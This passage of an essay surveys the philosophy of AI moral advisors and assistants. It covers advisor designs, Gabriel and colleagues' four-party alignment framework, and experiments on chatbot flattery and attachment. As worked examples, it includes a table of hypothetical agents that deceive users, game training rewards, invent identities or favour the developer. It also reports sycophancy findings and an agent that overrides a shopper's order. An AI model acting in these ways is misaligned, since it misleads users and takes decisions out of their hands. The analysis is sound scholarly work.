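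Their remedy is an "artificial moral advisor", a program that gathers information, processes it by moral criteria that the user supplies, and recommends the option that best meets them. It would work much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, except that the user could also ask for one that serves no meat from intensive farms. The Humane Eating Project, an American group, already had a similar app. Few people could write down a moral theory, so the advisor would ask users what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. It could also rank the options, and take a vegetarian partner's values into account when booking dinner for two.

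Giubilini and Savulescu's design for an AI moral advisor adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth. In 1952, Firth analysed moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react, for example with approval. Critics objected that no human could fit his description. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer, though they change several of the observer's features.

| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
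|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that matter by the user's criteria |
| Can picture and use all the facts at once | Handles far more facts than a person could |
| Is disinterested | Favours nobody, unless the user tells it to |
| Is dispassionate | Has no emotions, but can advise on which ones suit a situation |
| Is consistent | Gives the same advice for the same criteria and facts |
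| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is not a person, though its user is |

Firth's observer was also absolute, meaning that its judgements did not depend on anybody's point of view. Giubilini and Savulescu drop this requirement for two reasons. A working advisor needs some way to tell which facts are relevant, and Firth could not provide one without assuming an account of what morality is. People also disagree about morality, and the two philosophers want to respect each person's autonomy as a moral judge. Every recommendation is therefore conditional on the user's values. For example, the advisor might tell a user that she ought to eat at a particular restaurant if she wants to reduce animal suffering.

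Giubilini and Savulescu claim that such an advisor would enhance autonomy by letting people act on their own moral outlook. This is convincing in the case of the cup. The user knows what she wants and why, which satisfies Raz's condition that people act on reasons they understand, and she loses nothing she values by not becoming an expert on plastics. The claim is less convincing when her principles conflict. Their other example is a shopper who wants genuinely free-range eggs. If she also has a tight budget, choosing eggs requires deciding how much a hen's comfort is worth in dollars, and an app that recommends a single box makes that decision for her.

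Giubilini and Savulescu also put limits on the user's criteria. A panel of moral experts would give the software basic "moral filters" so that it never recommended killing or stealing, however sincerely a user believed in them. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing or stealing might very occasionally be right, and say that users should know not to consult the advisor about such cases. Experts could also prepare a Catholic version, for example, for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires of them on a given day. The two philosophers reject relativism and hope the advisor will eventually lead users towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". That hope is hard to reconcile with their claim about autonomy, because a program that uses information about a person's values to change those values resembles the hypernudges that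 worry Yeung.

Proponents' best argument that AI advice can strengthen judgement comes from cases where users dislike the advice. Suppose a man tells the software that he wants to do as much good as he can, impartially, and it recommends giving half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third. He might also conclude that he doesn't believe in maximising the good after all, and accept only a duty to help others when it requires little sacrifice. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements the search for reflective equilibrium. People find it difficult because they make exceptions for themselves without acknowledging them. Software that applies their principles without exceptions can show them what those principles require.

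### Questions instead of answers

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different AI moral advisor, a "Socratic assistant" that applies no set of values and gives no verdicts. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) describe it in *Rage against the authority machines*, the assistant would mainly ask questions, such as "What makes you think that?" or whether the user realises that two of her claims contradict each other. It might ask her why she worries about cows and not about chickens, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would find her the restaurant. It would also supply relevant facts, point out vague terms and bad logic, look for biases, and give examples of how other people have carried out similar decisions.

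Lara and Deckers object that a user of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor never has to understand how her values lead to its recommendations, so her moral skills may not improve much. Landes and colleagues build a general theory around this objection. They distinguish two ways one person can learn from another. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, that is deference. If he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, they call it inspiration. They divide AI moral advisors the same way, into authority machines and inspiration machines, and class Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as an authority machine.

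Deference is fine for the weather, so they have to explain why it is bad for morality. They give three reasons, each from earlier philosophers:

- Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Someone who has merely learned on good authority that she shouldn't steal from a friend won't know what to do in a case her teacher never mentioned.
- Iskra Fileva argues that everyone owes it to their community to use their own moral reasoning. People who only follow others are free-riding, and they leave bad authorities unchallenged.
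- Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that good character takes practice. A man who goes vegan because a philosopher friend told him to may behave well, but not because he has grasped what is wrong with eating meat.

These are good reasons against letting software settle moral questions, but they don't apply to the woman with the coffee cup, who defers to her advisor about plastics and bins. Landes and colleagues don't object to deferring about such facts. Their criticism applies to the parts of the earlier proposal where the software does the weighing, and to the ready-made Catholic and utilitarian versions, whose users don't have to know which principles they are following.

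They also doubt that disagreeable advice would make people think. Most people consider their own moral values superior to other people's, so a user who has entered hers may feel that she has done her moral thinking and accept whatever the system advises. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the same user to stop and reconsider. Settling this disagreement would require evidence about how people behave.

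An inspiration machine is also harder to build than it sounds. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question only in form. Conversely, a flat statement that steak is the right choice because it will give the most pleasure may start someone thinking. The effect depends on how the user treats the output. She has to take it seriously enough to think about it, but not so seriously that she obeys it. This takes effort, and she probably bought the product to save effort. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people expect assistants to make choices easier.

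The Socratic assistant is also less neutral than it looks. Benjamin Lang, an Oxford philosopher whose own design is described below, doubts that any questioner could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. An assistant that always asks about the hens and never about the farm workers favors one moral concern over another, and its user may find that harder to notice than a recommendation.

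### Who is giving the advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises an objection that better design can't remove. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. For example, a woman who nursed her father through dementia might tell a friend never to promise her own mother that she won't put her in a home. The friend would listen because of what the woman has been through, and because her face shows how hard it was. An app could produce the same sentence, but it has no face, and no life that could show it understands what it is talking about. In Sparrow's view, it therefore can't stand behind its words as a person can.

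The objection is most persuasive for decisions like the one in Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, where an imaginary couple, Ann and Greg, ask an app whether to have a child. It would be strange for them to follow the app's advice just because the app gave it, even if the advice were excellent.

The distinction between deference and inspiration offers a partial reply. Landes and colleagues imagine that Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij in which each accuses the other of messing up the statistics in their latest paper. One day, the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. If people can learn from a remark made without understanding, Ann and Greg can learn from an app's questions without granting it any moral authority. But Landes and colleagues also say that users must see the software as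 worth listening to, so some of Sparrow's objection still applies. An app can earn that standing on matters of fact and logic by being right about things its users can check, but it is much less clear how it could earn it on the subject of having children.

In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) focus on more everyday decisions. In their example, Flora is at a restaurant with friends, and after the conversation turns to climate change and animal welfare, she no longer knows what to order. They distinguish help given before a decision, such as information or practice cases, from help given on the spot. On-the-spot help doesn't have to tell the user what to do. If Flora is wondering whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly grilled, the software could remind her that she has previously regretted ignoring the cook's feelings.

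One problem they raise is that such assistants need sensitive moral data. To give Flora that reminder, the software must have a record of her regrets, and a list of someone's convictions, temptations and lapses would be valuable to an advertiser and dangerous in the hands of a hostile government. Another is that nobody can free the software from outside influence. Giubilini and Savulescu make some of this influence deliberate by asking experts to write the filters. They could correctly reply that human advisers are influenced too, but Flora knows her friends' leanings, such as which of them is vegan, and can take them into account.

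The other problem is that users may adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. Inspiration machines address this, but they work poorly when a user must decide quickly. When the waiter comes to take her order, Flora has about ten seconds, which is enough time to follow a recommendation but not to have a Socratic dialogue. Help ahead of time suits her better, because she can argue about the ethics of eating fish and chickens at leisure and know what she thinks before she goes to lunch.

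### What people want from an advisor

All these proposals rely on guesses about users. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) warned in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people would probably react to such advice very differently than its designers expect. A recent experiment tests one part of this, the kind of advisor people would choose.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a standard questionnaire. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. Three chatbots gave advice on each one. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option a participant's values favoured, and built the chatbots to match the participant in different ways. For someone who values caring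 for others above achievement and is wondering whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children, the advice might be:

- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children (same decision, same values).
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later (same decision, different values).
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children in the long run (different decision, same values).

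When asking for advice, participants chose the chatbot that shared their values but made the opposite decision 40% of the time. That was about 10 percentage points more often than the chatbot that matched only their decision, and 8 points more often than the one that matched both. Participants then chose which of the three, if any, they would consult on a new task, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. The preference for the chatbot that shared only their values weakened, and no chatbot was a consistent favourite. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting, rising to 38% of choices about acting.

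Park and colleagues' design can't quite establish that people want an adviser who cares about the same things and disagrees with them, a finding that would support Lara and Deckers. The "opposite" decision was the opposite of the one the questionnaire predicted, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the same value can lead people to different actions. A mother who puts her children first may think that taking the promotion is best for them, in which case the third chatbot agreed with both her values and her decision.

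The experiment also does not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, which is the central issue in the argument about deference. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice influenced people's moral judgements. If that is typical, the worry about authority machines is more than theoretical, because people who were checking the reasons should have noticed the inconsistency. The rise from 12% to 38% is easier to interpret, although the tasks were hypothetical. It suggests that many people who would ask a chatbot for advice would not let it act on their behalf.

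### Coaching and hard choices

A coach helps with long-term projects, such as getting fit or changing career. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of uses in education and health, distinguishes coaching systems built for one task from general chatbots that people now use for the same purposes. Most evidence of benefits comes from the purpose-built systems. The review puts flattery first among the risks of general chatbots, citing a study in which 11 language models affirmed users 49% more than human respondents did.

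Agreement is a particular problem with the kind of decision that *AI-assisted rational decision-making* examines. For example, someone has to choose between becoming a physician to help people and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. Neither career is better for her, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a small rise in doctors' pay would settle the matter, and it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and the choice between them a hard choice. On this view, the chooser can't discover which option is right. She has to commit to one, and by committing she creates a new reason, such as wanting to be a person who takes responsibility for others.

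The article suggests that AI can help people commit themselves to a choice. Someone choosing a career might find a reason to commit to one through a conversation with the software, or might read a reason in a text it has written and make it her own. The objection that this makes the software the author of her decision seems too quick, because people often take their reasons from novels, teachers and grandparents, and nobody thinks less of their choices. But unlike a grandparent, the software can write a new and eloquent case for whichever career she is leaning towards that day.

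Coaching raises a difficulty that moral advice about cups and restaurants does not. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor starts from principles its user already holds, so she can check its recommendations against them. In a hard choice, she is still forming the principle she would need to check the advice against. A coach can have the most influence in such choices, and neither she nor anyone else could easily show that its influence was improper.

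*Design Sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, measures good AI help by whether people would endorse their decisions. One of its proposals is to train recommendation systems on users' considered values and long-term approval instead of short-term engagement. This would clearly help someone who wishes he watched fewer videos. But if a physician might have been a philosopher, her later approval is weak evidence that she chose well, since either career would probably have shaped her into someone who approved of it.

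### The Anchoring Problem

A personalised advisor reasons from a model of its user's own values instead of a fixed moral theory. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest training a language model on a person's writing and other information about them, so that it can show them what they value and how their values have changed. The advisor would then not have to rely on users' descriptions of themselves, which was a weakness of the questionnaire in the 2017 proposal. Giubilini and colleagues also want the advisor to help people reflect on who they wish to become, but are unsure whether the technology can provide such insights.

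Lang (2025) presents the most detailed design in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. He gives three reasons to prefer personalised advisors to generic ones, such as a Calvinist or a utilitarian chatbot. First, a person has no reason to choose the Calvinist chatbot unless she is already something of a Calvinist. Second, generic principles give her little guidance on her own situation, such as deciding on care for a dying parent. Third, a generic advisor can't change as she does. It will keep defending the same doctrine and treat her doubts as errors to explain away.

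Lang's advisor builds two models of its user, from interviews and questionnaires and perhaps from data such as purchases and search history. One is a "digital duplicate" of the user as she is now. The other is a projection of her "aspirational self", the person she wants to be. The advisor compares them and gives whatever advice it predicts will bring the first closer to the second. Imagine that she is staying with a family abroad, and her host has generously cooked a meat dish. The duplicate is a lapsed vegetarian and the aspirational self is a strict one, so the advisor encourages her to decline. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in this description at all. Lang sees three possible explanations:

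- The models are wrong, and she never had this ideal.
- The models were right, but her values have really changed.
- The models are still right, and she is making excuses or doesn't know her own mind.

The advisor has to work out whether a user's values have really changed, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds on to the values she started with, so it will miss a real change of heart. One that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she says now, so it will indulge every lapse. If she says she "never" cared about vegetarianism, that suggests a mistake in the models, while saying she "no longer" cares suggests a change. But someone who is making excuses will say the same things. People can easily move from "I find this very hard" to "this asks too much of anyone", and sometimes they do so honestly. The man who gave up on maximising the good after hearing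 what he would have to give up may have honestly changed his mind, or he may have been making excuses.

To tell them apart, Lang borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Some desires compete only for time, as when a visitor has one day in a town with fine hiking trails and a great orchestra. She can love both without contradiction. Other desires involve two opposed ways of valuing the same thing. For an aspiring vegetarian, the taste of meat doesn't count at all from her considered point of view, but it counts a great deal from the one she is trying to leave behind. She can't weigh the two against each other because each excludes what matters from the other. On Callard's account, weakness of will means acting on the view one has rejected while knowing better.

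Lang concludes that an AI advisor should normally support the views its user has endorsed on reflection, but let the user challenge them. A new value often starts out weaker than the view it conflicts with. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An advisor loyal to Huck's considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

### Reasoning together

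Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the advisor and the user each have to give reasons. The advisor contributes its record of what she has said and done, and she contributes her experience of her own life, which it can't observe. If she disowns an ideal, it asks what has changed, how she felt when she heard its advice, and whether she has met similar demands before. She has to defend only the claim that her new values are hers, not the values themselves. A sudden, large change with no apparent cause needs a better explanation than a small one. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the advisor leaves its models as they are and waits.

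This kind of advisor is more demanding than a Socratic assistant because it may disagree with the user about herself. Lang thinks it can do so without taking over, since it only refuses to update its models and she can still eat the meat. The evidence it would use is less reliable than the procedure. Lang treats a feeling of having betrayed oneself as a sign of weakness, and estrangement from the old ideal as a sign of real change. But a man who lost his faith twenty years ago may still feel guilty about eating meat on a Friday. Lang accepts that such signs can mislead, and relies on further conversation to correct them.

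Lang takes seriously the risk that the advisor will create the values it claims to find. People tend to trust machines too much, and a user who thinks the software knows her better than she does may accept a false account of herself and then change to match it. Lang suggests that by default the advisor should stick to plain text and factual claims, and he points out that advertisers, politicians and relatives already influence what people value. He also considers users with terrible ideals, such as an aspiring eugenicist. Filters could exclude the worst cases, and Lang expects bad values to survive self-examination less well than good ones, though he offers little evidence for this.

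### The dispute with Queloz and Leuenberger

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) argues that language models benefit from the way truths fit together, because they can infer missing truths from known ones, but that truths about what people ought to do may not fit together in this way. He therefore doubts that software can work out a person's values by extending a pattern. For example, if we know that a woman values both honesty and kindness, we cannot infer what she should say about her friend's bad novel. She has to decide that herself, and in Queloz's view a personalised advisor merely tries to predict what she must decide.

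Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, replied that if practical deliberation is personal in this way, people should prefer generalist advisors. Queloz calls this counterintuitive, but one way to make sense of it is to consider the woman with the novelist friend. If a generalist advisor sets out what a Kantian and a utilitarian would each tell her friend, she can see that the decision is still hers, whereas a personalised advisor gives her an answer in her own voice, which she may mistake for a decision she has already made. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops Leuenberger's line of thought and finds fundamental limits in both kinds of advisor.

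Lang answers that the objection applies only to advisors that dictate to their users. In co-reasoning, the user still decides, and Lang agrees with Queloz that AI can help people carry the burden of agency but shouldn't relieve them of it. This answers the objection about who decides, but it doesn't fully answer the point about prediction, because the aspirational self that every conversation starts from is itself a prediction.

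Queloz added a political objection in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). He draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought liberal societies should prevent the worst evils before pursuing the greatest goods. The worst evil here is that a company or a state could use personalised advisors to manipulate people. Even an honest advisor has an advantage in any argument, because it can reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and few users could answer that. Queloz also fears that personalisation turns political problems into private ones. For example, an advisor might coach a worker on budgeting when the problem is that her wages are too low to live on.

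He proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations, the public should be able to contest the norms advisors work by, and advisors should recognise that citizens have some burdens that can't be tailored to the individual.

Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts the first constraint and, with reservations about how far democratic control should go, the second. He rejects the third because an advisor that pushed civic duties on a user who didn't share them would no longer be personalised. On manipulation, he says that the kind of advisor he describes would take in information only from its user once they were paired, so third parties could influence it only through its basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change. He treats whether companies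 would stick to this design as a separate question, and one that is hard to answer. But Queloz was asking that question. A user can't inspect what goes into her advisor and would have to take the provider's word for it.

Lang is more persuasive about the 132 occasions when the user wanted to be a vegetarian. He argues that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that nobody would complain if thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the pattern in her own diary. But thirty friends don't all work for one company, and some of them would disagree with the others. She can also read the whole diary. An advisor could mislead her without saying anything false by mentioning the 132 occasions and leaving out the 90 when she didn't want to be a vegetarian.

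### Buying eggs without a conversation

A user and an AI can reason together only when both are present. An AI advisor can leave a question unresolved for weeks because nothing happens until the user acts, but an agent told to make a purchase has to either choose something to buy or buy nothing.

Suppose a shopper told his AI assistant last spring that he cares how hens live and wants to buy only free-range eggs. One evening he asks it for the cheapest dozen eggs it can have delivered, much as Fowler asked Operator. The cheapest eggs cost $4 and come from caged hens, while the cheapest free-range eggs cost $7. The assistant has his profile and credit card, and he has put his phone away. All three of Lang's explanations fit this case.

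| Why he asked for the cheapest | If the agent keeps to the profile | If the agent follows the request |
|---|---|---|
| The profile was wrong, and he never cared much about hens | He pays $3 for somebody else's ideal | He gets what he wanted |
| He has changed his mind | The agent overrules him | He gets what he wanted |
| He still cares, but he is tired and wasn't thinking about hens | He gets the eggs he would have chosen on reflection | He breaks his own rule without noticing |

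The agent can't tell which row applies, because Lang's advisor would look for "never" or "no longer" and the shopper has not mentioned hens. Keeping to the profile also has a much stronger effect than it did in Lang's design. When Lang's advisor refused to accept that its user had changed, it could only argue with her, and she could still eat her host's dinner. When the agent refuses, it overrides the shopper's choice and different eggs arrive.

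Following the shopper's request for cheap eggs is probably safer for a single order, since it is what he asked for, but a year of such orders corrupts his profile. Lang allows purchases to count as evidence of what a user values, and the shopper's account will show fifty boxes of eggs from caged hens. A later comparison of his ideals with his behaviour would suggest that he had stopped caring about hens, when he had only asked for cheap eggs and let the software choose the box. An agent that learns from purchases therefore has to distinguish the products the user chose from those it chose for him.

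The obvious solution is for the agent to ask him. One message before payment, giving both prices and mentioning what he said in the spring, would return the decision to him. This brief co-reasoning is enough for a purchase as small as eggs. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly recommends systems that ask users well-chosen questions instead of nudging them towards a predetermined option. An agent that asked about every item in the basket would be useless, so it should ask only when an order conflicts with something the user has said he cares about.

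He could also have the conversation in advance, as Flora could before lunch. On a calm evening, he might tell the agent to buy free-range eggs if they cost up to $3 more and to check with him otherwise. That rule would have covered this order, and it would be his own. But it would stay in force even after he lost his job or went vegan, unless the agent asked him from time to time whether he still wanted it.

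If the assistant asks the user whether to order eggs and he doesn't answer, it should leave them out, since at worst he goes without an omelette until he replies. Waiting for an answer would serve him badly if he had sworn off short flights, asked for the cheapest way to get to his sister's wedding, and gone to bed an hour before the fare went up.

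## The relationship between assistant, user, developer and society

Danaher and the designers of moral advisors mostly ask how a sensible person should use an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues ask on what terms the user, the assistant, the company that built it and everybody else should deal with one another. The difference matters once agents act alone, because a duty on the company still applies when the user isn't watching. Danaher tells users to be discerning about who made their software, but someone who is asleep while an agent changes their phone contract can't be discerning until the morning.

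Engineers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to act on the right goals. Part of the problem is technical, and the rest is deciding which goals are right. Discussions of that choice often consider one machine serving one person or a group. Gabriel and colleagues think that discussions about assistants should consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society.

### Four parties and eight failures

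The user hopes the assistant will further their preferences, interests and values. The developer, which is usually also the provider, determines the assistant's abilities and limits and has its own aims. A company wants revenue, a state has national priorities, and even a volunteer programmer may want a reputation. Society includes people who have never used the assistant, and at a minimum the assistant should not impose certain harms on them.

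Gabriel and colleagues count the assistant as a fourth party, even though they assume that it has no moral standing and so nobody can treat it unfairly. They include it because software can end up pursuing goals that none of the people involved would endorse, for example by nudging users towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, which can happen in six ways. It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, which adds two more. The phone-contract agent could fail in any of these eight ways.

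| What goes wrong | How it could happen with the phone contract |
|---|---|
| The assistant's goal wins at the user's expense | Its training rewarded completed switches, so it exaggerates the faults of a contract he should have kept |
| The assistant's goal wins at society's expense | To get his consent, it tells him that a rival network's masts cause illness, and he repeats this to his neighbours |
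| The user gains at society's expense | It signs him up under six invented names to collect new-customer discounts |
| The developer gains at the user's expense | It picks a network that pays the provider a commission, although another is $10 a month cheaper |
| The developer gains at society's expense | The provider skips testing to launch early, and its agents swamp the networks' cancellation lines with duplicate requests |
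| Society gains at the user's expense | On vague security grounds, the state bars agents from choosing foreign-owned networks, including the only one with a signal in his kitchen |
| The user loses and nobody gains | It cancels the old contract a week before the new one starts |
| Society loses and nobody gains | It garbles foreign names on application forms, so the networks keep rejecting people who have them |

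The list deliberately omits an assistant that favours its user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections, for example, might deprive a company of data it could have sold, but Gabriel and colleagues don't count this as a moral failing. They also don't object if a user ignores the software's goals, provided nobody else is harmed.

The list is most useful for separating failures that look the same to the user. In four of these cases, he sees only that he has a bad deal, but each would need a different fix: better training for the first, rules about commissions for the fourth, a political argument for the sixth, and ordinary debugging for the seventh.

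### Why pleasing the user is not enough

The simplest goal for an assistant would be to give users what they choose. Companies already train models largely on people's ratings and clicks. Gabriel and colleagues object that the preferences people reveal in these ways may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Someone who asks for a "better" phone contract has an underspecified preference, and someone who chooses a contract without noticing the cancellation fee has a misinformed one. Adaptive preferences are those people have fitted to their circumstances. For example, a villager who has had no phone signal for ten years may say he doesn't care about having one.

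*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several possible goals for alignment that are easy to confuse, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are the ones people show by choosing, while ideal preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the facts and had time to think. For example, a man who wishes he watched fewer videos still reveals a preference for unlimited data each time he plays one.

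What would be good for him depends on what well-being is, and philosophers have three main theories. A hedonist would add up the pleasure and pain of his evenings. A desire theorist would try to work out which of his desires counts. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and close friendships, are good for him whatever he wants, so an evening with friends may be better for him even if he would rather watch videos. Gabriel and colleagues don't choose between the theories. They insist that assistants should not make users' lives worse, but leave open whether assistants should set out to make them better.

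They replace momentary preferences with a three-part standard. An assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits him, when he has asked for help, and in a way he expects. The first part rules out flattery, the second rules out meddling, and the third rules out surprises such as Fowler's eggs. The agent may therefore point out that unlimited data costs $15 more and ask whether he wants it, but it may not leave out the unlimited data for his own good without telling him.

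Gabriel and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could draw up several plans that balance the user's goals differently, and let him pick one. That would work well for choosing a contract, though he would still have to do some of the work he was trying to avoid.

A company that wants to benefit users also has to measure whether it does, and convenient measures can be misleading. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in how well they said their lives were going. In another study, people given a deliberately worsened search engine succeeded as often as people with the normal one because they had learned to work around its faults. A high success rate for an agent could likewise mean that its users have adapted to its faults.

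### What makes a relationship appropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what would make a long relationship with an assistant appropriate. They use "appropriate" to mean only "not inappropriate", so that people can decide for themselves what kind of relationship, if any, they want with software.

They think assistants differ from earlier tools in several ways. Assistants speak fluently, say "I", and may remember last month's conversation, all of which encourages people to treat them as human. Assistants also act with little supervision. They have many uses, which makes it hard to know which rules apply. For example, a child may start confiding in the software that teaches her to code, and a good coding tutor isn't necessarily safe to confide in. Finally, when someone uses one assistant for everything, a single failure can disrupt much of their life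 at once.

Manzini and colleagues judge such relationships by four values taken from the ethics of human relationships, the first of which is benefit. A friendship doesn't have to be beneficial every week, but something is wrong if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Developers should therefore test for abusive output and bad advice before release, and keep checking afterwards. In 2023, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas.

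Flourishing is the same concern over the longer term, and is about whether people can grow into who they want to be. A companion who always agrees is pleasant but never shows people their mistakes, and those used to such company may also lose patience with friends who disagree with them. Manzini and colleagues mostly offer design questions here, such as how far to personalise an assistant, whether to remind people how long they have been talking to it, and whether it should ever challenge what they want. They don't think everyone has to use an assistant for self-improvement.

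Autonomy requires consent from someone who is capable of giving it, is free from coercion, and knows the relevant facts. A user who accepts the terms and conditions on the first day has hardly consented to what the assistant may be doing three years later. Developers should also not design assistants to make users emotionally dependent, for instance by having the assistant say "I missed you", and should test for unintended dependence. People depend on each other too, but a manipulative friend risks anger and the loss of the friendship, while software has nothing comparable to lose.

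In early 2023 the company Luka removed some features from its Replika companions, and distressed users felt they had lost a best friend. Users can also depend on an assistant for practical help. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't register for a scheme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, he has neither form of help. They argue that a company whose users depend on it this much owes them care, meaning a commitment to meeting their needs, and should protect them from harm when it ends the service. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* adds that companies should say how long they will support an agent and let users take their data elsewhere.

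Danaher advises users to keep up a skill if they are likely to lose access to the assistant. This advice can be hard to follow because the provider often decides whether they lose access, and it may not know until it sets its next budget.

### What people like and what is good for them

Much of this would be unnecessary if people could easily tell which assistants were good for them, but two large experiments suggest that they often can't.

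The first is about flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison mentioned earlier, in which language models affirmed users far more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

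The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

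These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's side, and some of the flattered people may have been right. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a conversation, so nobody knows how many people still hadn't apologized a week later. The central finding doesn't depend on these limitations. People thought more highly of the answers that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

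The second experiment lasted a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and encouraging friendship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also chose at random whether each person would discuss personal and emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model would remember that person's earlier conversations.

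| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, over the month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time, but still became more attached to them than others did to the cold ones. Across all versions, 23% of participants grew more attached while enjoying the conversations less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

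None of this made people noticeably happier or less lonely. The warm versions did no measurable harm either, so "dependence" here means something much milder than addiction. People who had talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about British government policy.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's memory of its user deepens the bond between them, as Manzini and colleagues suspect, and found that memory mostly made no difference. Users of the warm versions tended to think the software was tailored to them even when it wasn't.

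Telling people that they are talking to an AI may weaken their attachment to it without reducing its influence on them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 492 people, in which AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Cheng and colleagues found that people who knew a reply came from an AI trusted it less but were swayed by it just as much. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to seeing faces in clouds. Fluent language used to come only from people, so readers sense a mind behind it even when they know better.

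All these experiments tested conversation, not assistants that act for their users. Acting for someone might strengthen the bond. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, for example, describes hypothetical agents that buy their users presents. It might also provide a check, because users can compare what an agent tells them with the results of its actions. A chatbot can tell a man for years that he was right about his sister, but if an agent tells him he has a good phone contract, the bill will eventually show him what he is paying.

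Kirk and colleagues' results complicate one recommendation in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. The paper calls it promising to train agents on which responses people prefer, but also warns against agents that serve only short-term preferences. Both positions can be right if people's feedback matches the judgment they would make later. But feedback from Kirk and colleagues' participants after one conversation would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm versions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) addresses this problem and recommends that developers train for long-term well-being instead. In the case of the phone contract, a modest step would be to ask the user what he thinks of the contract after the third bill.

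### Ranking the parties

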